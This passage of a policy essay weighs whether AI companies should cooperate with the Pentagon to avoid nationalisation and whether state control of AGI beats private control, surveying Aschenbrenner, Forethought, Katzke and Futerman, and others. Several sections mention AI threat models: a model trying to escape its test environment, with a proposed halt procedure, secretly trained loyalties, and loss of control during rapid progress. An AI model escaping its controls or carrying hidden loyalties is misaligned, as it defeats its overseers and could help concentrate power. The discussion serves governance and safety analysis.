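| White House Accord | Signed | Google, OpenAI and xAI signed |
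| Incident reporting | Covered | Covered |
| Talk of a government stake | Trump said he might seek one | OpenAI discussed giving up 5% |
| Loss of ownership or management | None | None |

The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. This may be because OpenAI cooperated or because its models posed different risks, and outsiders can't tell which. The last row shows no difference between the two companies. OpenAI, which cooperated, is the company closest to having the state as a shareholder, though Altman had raised the idea himself.

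### When cooperation pays

The condition set out with the argument's five premises counted only the risk of takeover. A company facing the Pentagon also has to count the other punishments for refusing. Cooperation then pays only if

(p_r − p_c) × L + S > C.

Here p_r is the chance of takeover after refusing, and p_c the chance after cooperating. L is the loss from a takeover, S the expected loss from other sanctions for refusing, and C the loss from accepting the state's terms. S includes blacklisting, lost customers and export controls like those Michael threatened in October. C includes resignations, lost users, and any harm the company expects the military to do with its model.

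All the numbers below are invented.

| Case | p_r | p_c | L | S | C | Left side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk and sanctions | 4% | 3% | 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Cooperate |
| Takeover risk only | 4% | 3% | 100 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Refuse |
| Sanctions only | 4% | 4% | 100 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Cooperate |
| Cooperation raises the takeover risk | 4% | 6% | 100 | 5 | 4 | −2 + 5 = 3 | Refuse |

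When the company faces both sanctions and a possible takeover, five of the six points in favour of cooperating come from sanctions. Without the sanctions, the company should refuse, even though a takeover would be 25 times as bad as signing. If cooperation makes no difference to the chance of takeover, the company should still sign to avoid the sanctions. An executive in that position who tells his staff that he signed to avoid nationalisation is giving them the wrong reason.

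The fourth case would apply if a supplier became so important to the armed forces that the government felt it had to take control. Nobody knows whether that effect outweighs the goodwill a company earns by signing, so an adviser who assumes that p_c is below p_r is assuming premise 4.

Without sanctions, cooperation would have to cut the chance of takeover by more than four percentage points to be worthwhile. No event in 2026 shows an effect that large. The evidence that sanctions are a real risk is much stronger, because the government has already imposed them.

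But S depends on the courts. Suppose a full boycott like the one Hegseth announced would cost the company 11, and a designation that covers only defence work would cost 1. If the company thinks there is a 60% chance that judges will stop the boycott, S is 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5, as in the table. If it thinks the chance is 90%, S falls to 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. The left side of the condition is then 3, and refusing becomes the better choice. Judge Lin's ruling against the boycott therefore lowers S for every AI company that negotiates with the Pentagon, while the D.C. Circuit's decision to uphold the narrower designation raises it.

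### One refusal and a joint refusal

The chance that a company is taken over after refusing to cooperate depends heavily on what other companies do. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other suppliers were ready, and seizing the company would have given it little that it couldn't buy elsewhere.

OpenAI's cooperation may have protected Anthropic from a takeover in 2026. By signing, OpenAI made it less urgent for the government to force Anthropic to hand over Claude. This supports Karp's case as advice to the industry, because he can say that somebody has to supply the armed forces, but weakens it as advice to a single company, which can refuse in relative safety as long as its rivals cooperate.

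If every leading company had refused together, as the employees' letter urged, the Pentagon could not have turned to a competitor. It would have had to accept limits, make do with weaker or downloadable models, or force a company to cooperate. A joint refusal would make both a takeover and a concession by the Pentagon more likely.

With the same invented values of 100 for the loss from takeover, 4 for the loss from signing and 3% for the chance of takeover after signing, the average loss from signing is 4 + 3 = 7. If all the companies refuse, assume that the chance of takeover is still 3% if the Pentagon gives way but 20% if it doesn't. This leaves out other sanctions, since the Pentagon could hardly blacklist every supplier at once. The companies should then refuse together only if they think the chance of the Pentagon giving way is above about 76%, which would be a risky assumption during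 a war.

They would also find it hard to stay united. Each company would know that the first to sign could win the contracts, the goodwill and perhaps better terms than those who signed later. OpenAI made its deal within hours of the deadline. Google, whose staff had written half of the joint letter's appeal to solidarity, accepted less favourable terms two months later.

A formal pact among the companies might also be illegal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., had engaged in price-fixing when they jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. AI companies could answer that they were acting on principle rather than for money, and courts have been more lenient toward political boycotts. But they would still be competitors agreeing on what to withhold from a customer. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies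 that would investigate them, is also run by a leader of the Super Intelligence Force.

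## Would government control be worse than private control?

Those calculations set the loss from a takeover at 100, as if everyone agreed that it would be very bad. The owners and managers of an AI company probably agree, but other people can dispute the argument's fifth premise, that takeover is worse than cooperation. Some people who expect very powerful AI soon would welcome state control.

Writers on this question are mostly thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, and the superintelligence that might follow. They usually compare today's competing companies with a single state project that does all the country's most advanced AI work. That is the most extreme form of state control, so their arguments apply only partly to a government that seizes one company and leaves its rivals alone.

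### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He called it "The Project". He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

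He wrote that this didn't have to be "literal nationalization". It might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or like a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. He noted that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by comparison his plan left a great deal in private hands. After the most dangerous period, he expected companies to develop civilian uses themselves, as Boeing did when it used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

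Aschenbrenner described this mainly as a forecast, but he also called the Project the only sane option. His first reason was theft. He thought a private company probably couldn't withstand a full Chinese effort to steal a model's weights, and a spy who copies the weights has the model. The company would need help from the intelligence agencies, extreme vetting, constant monitoring of its researchers and physical protection for its data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that every leading American laboratory is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has a way in. Outsiders can't easily check that, but the concern has official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse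 notes.

His second reason was that a chief executive in command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He asked readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for a long time. He wrote that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost the power struggle that followed.

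His third reason concerned both safety and competition with China. If the United States were a year ahead of China, it could spend three months investigating a worrying test result and still be ahead. A company that paused alone would fall behind its American rivals, so Aschenbrenner wanted one chain of command that could decide when to use up some of the lead.

All three reasons are much stronger if superintelligence is only a few years away. Aschenbrenner conceded that ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed more slowly. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has advanced very quickly since then, which weakens the objection somewhat, but nobody has shown that the last steps will be as quick.

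His case also depends on trusting the government. He wrote that the country would need the Project "regardless of the Administration", which may be the hardest part for readers to accept after 2026. Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Aschenbrenner could answer that a court stopped them, as it should. But the court could stop them because Anthropic was a separate company with its own lawyers.

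### How the forecast stands

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checked his predictions as of 21 May 2026, found that most of his technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course, but most of his political ones had not. The companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions, the democracies hadn't formed a coalition, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project. The government had also loosened export controls, although Aschenbrenner wanted it to protect the American lead.

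The federal government has become more active since May, with the export order against Anthropic, the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force. But none of these resembles a merger, and even the $46 billion requested for government-owned AI infrastructure appears stalled in Congress. In the same year, the Pentagon expelled one of the companies the Project would most need.

Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't failed yet, because he allowed until 2028. It would also be difficult to disprove, because people could interpret the same outcome in different ways. If every frontier company ended up with classified contracts, cleared staff and government guards, Aschenbrenner could reasonably say that the Project had arrived, while Alex Karp could say that cooperation had prevented nationalisation.

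### Altman's remark

Sam Altman said something similar on the weekend after OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Altman held an open question session on X to defend the deal. According to Futurism, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this was very likely to happen.

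Altman's reason was democratic authority. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the state. He also said the government had not threatened OpenAI to get the deal, which, if true, is more evidence that OpenAI didn't sign out of fear.

In the same session, Altman promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. This is in tension with his preference for a government project, in which no outside company could make such a promise. He can hold both views only if he expects the government to respect the Constitution without a supplier's help. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

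### Concentrated power and lost competition

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one project with several and concluded that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought called the paper a rough research note and was very unsure of the conclusion, but was sure that nobody should be confident of the opposite.

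Competing companies have the skill and motive to expose each other's misconduct. Forethought's most worrying example is a secret loyalty, where someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. If there were only one project, few people outside it would have the expertise to notice. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models. A single project could keep its best models to itself, which would widen its lead over everyone else and raise the chance that a small group could use them to take power.

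A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. The government could, for instance, require it to let several companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought observed that a government can reverse such rules, whereas a company that stops competing loses its customers.

Forethought agreed that the government could protect one project better than a private company could protect itself. But one project would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. This seems the best reply to Aschenbrenner's first reason. The danger of theft justifies guards, vetting and help from the intelligence agencies, but the state can supply these without owning a company.

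Forethought also doubted that centralisation is inevitable. Suppose that training an AGI costs $100 billion and that selling its services brings in $250 billion. Two companies could each train one, split the revenue and make a profit of $25 billion, so rising costs alone wouldn't reduce the number of companies to one. Forethought expected the government to be heavily involved however many projects there were, but thought that contracts and partnerships would be enough to achieve this. Its comparison is therefore close to the one in the fifth premise, between companies that work with the state and a state-run project.

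The conclusion depends on which disaster seems most likely. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thinks it is 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to end the race between companies. The researchers' case against government control is also weaker if the state seizes only one company, because the others would still compete with it. However, the government would then own one competitor while deciding whether the rest may release their models.

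### Who could object from inside

A state project would also give politicians direct control over safety work. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Today that is a demand on suppliers, and a company that disagrees can spend longer on testing and risk losing the contract. In a state project, an official with that view could order the next training run. Aschenbrenner was right that private companies also cut corners for commercial reasons, but one company can keep a safety measure that another drops.

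Staff would find it harder to protest under government control. Employees of Google and OpenAI have signed open letters, resigned, talked to reporters and filed a court brief in support of a competitor. Aschenbrenner's own security plan includes constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Researchers who warned the public about a danger might be disclosing classified information, which can be a crime.

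Legal protection for such people is uncertain. The law that covers contractors who report wrongdoing applies to "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse explains that this could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they might arrive. A researcher who thinks a new model has a 5% chance of escaping its controls has good reason to speak up, but may not have a "specific" danger to report.

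### A faster international race

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argued against racing China, starting from two assumptions that supporters of a race need. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and act to survive.

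If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. If American security were poor, China could steal the results and keep up, but better security would give it more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner himself expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

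Katzke and Futerman described two more dangers. A country could gain a decisive lead only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. And whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could use it at home, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual way, swaps these last two numbers, but that would contradict their definition.) If *r* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back gives an average of 10*r* and racing gives 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*. Holding back is better whenever *r* is above one ninth,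 or about 11%, so inspectors would not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman also thought very large data centres would be hard to hide.

Most of this depends on valuing a solo win at 2. Someone who thinks winning alone would secure freedom for everyone might value it at 12. Racing is then worth 12*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 11*r*, which is always more than the 10*r* from holding back, so no amount of trust would make that person hold back. Aschenbrenner seems closer to this view. The disagreement is about how good victory would be, and in particular whether the winner could control the AI and whether voters could control the winner.

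The paper is less useful for choosing between state and private control, because private companies could run the same race. Private ownership of the superintelligence might not reassure China much if the Pentagon had a contract to use it for anything lawful. A state project would probably look more threatening than several companies selling office software. But a government that ran the only American project could promise to stop it, and foreign inspectors would have fewer places to check.

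### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asked how the government could centralise AGI development more safely, but took no position on whether it should. She proposed seven features for such a project, including an internal audit team, a unit to prepare for crises with other countries, and research into verifying international agreements. The most concrete features are about who may stop the work.

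If a junior engineer noticed during training that a model was trying to escape its test environment, she could halt the run at once through a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate him. Within an hour or so, her team would have to justify the halt to the project's risk staff. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and a board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. The procedure is based on one in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

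The board would need a supermajority vote to let work continue at several points, such as before training begins or before staff start using a new model. The technical team would have to give evidence that the next step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that anyone could yet produce such evidence for much more advanced models, so she expected pauses. A single project could pause without losing ground to an American competitor.

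Her design assumes a government that wants to hear bad news and will let a board overrule it. Congress would have to give the board legal authority, and even then a president who could dismiss its members might get the vote he wanted. The board Hegseth set up in January 2026 does the opposite, meeting monthly to remove requirements that slow AI down.

### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge preferred a compromise between a state project and private companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would share the cost of training frontier models. He compared it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which he admitted is notorious for delays and overspending.

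He ranked three ways of developing advanced AI on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one researcher's judgement, but his comparison of the first two columns bears directly on the fifth premise. He thought a national project would be more legitimate, secure and safe than private companies, but more likely to provoke a race or a war, easier to misuse and harder to set up. The ranks add up to 16 for each. The total means little because it treats every quality as equally important, but it shows how much the answer depends on which dangers worry a reader most.

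Belfield thought outright nationalisation very unlikely, because of the cost and the lawsuits and because the government would want willing partners. In his plan the companies would keep making money from AI. But once the partnership had proved successful, it might absorb the remaining projects and eventually become the only buyer of the best chips. A company that stayed out could then no longer train frontier models, and would face a choice much like the one in Karp's warning without having been nationalised.

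Allies would mostly have a right to be consulted, and Washington would make the final decisions. The allies' power would come from being able to withdraw money, staff or supplies, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories needed to make advanced chips. The plan assumes that the allies trust Washington and that Washington is willing to share. Both looked less likely after June 2026, when Washington's order to Anthropic cut off users in allied countries without warning.

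Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published as unfinished work that Forethought didn't plan to continue, explores how an international project might work. In an interview about the series, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discussed copying Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and other countries founded in the 1960s, and treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon. Another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, raises the possibility that whoever builds AGI first could in practice become the world's government. If so, it would matter a great deal which countries had a vote, and American ownership, public or private, would look bad to most of the world.

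Forethought's 2024 note describes a more modest central project, which would be allowed only to carry out the first, most expensive stage of training and test the result for safety. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the domestic race at the most dangerous stage and keep competition afterwards. It would work only if the project couldn't ignore these limits once it had the most powerful model, and Forethought hadn't seen a way to ensure this that it trusted.

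### What this does to the advice to cooperate

Readers who agree with Aschenbrenner have no reason to accept the advice to cooperate *in order to avoid takeover*. They may still want companies to serve the military, as he does, because they think the companies have a duty to or because it prepares the way for the Project. But if a takeover would be good, the belief that a Pentagon contract makes one less likely is a reason not to sign it.

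People who fear state power have a different problem. The condition from the last section, without the other sanctions, was that cooperation pays if

(p_r − p_c) × L > C,

that is, if the drop in the chance of takeover, multiplied by the loss from one (L), exceeds the loss from signing (C). Suppose that what someone dreads about a takeover is officials using AI to watch or control citizens with nobody in a position to refuse. An "any lawful use" contract already lets officials do some of that. If signing brings about a fraction *f* of the harm she fears, then C = *f* × L, and the condition becomes

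p_r − p_c > *f*.

L drops out because the contract's harm grows in proportion to the harm of a takeover, so thinking a takeover would be worse doesn't strengthen her case for signing. If signing would lower the chance of takeover from 4% to 3%, she should refuse whenever the contract would do more than 1% of the harm she fears from a takeover.

She might still decide to sign. A company that remains private can go to court, publish its concerns and decline the next contract, so *f* may be very small. It may also be small because Google and xAI already supply the Pentagon, and one more model adds little to what officials can do. Contract limits such as OpenAI's would reduce it further, if they work. She would need to look at the terms on offer to decide, and the general warning about nationalisation doesn't cover those.

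The fifth premise supports signing most strongly when the owner would hate to lose the company and has few worries about what the military will do with the model. For that owner, L is large and C is small. Karp was speaking to a room of founders and investors, many of whom may fit that description. Employees, customers and other citizens have less reason to share their ranking.
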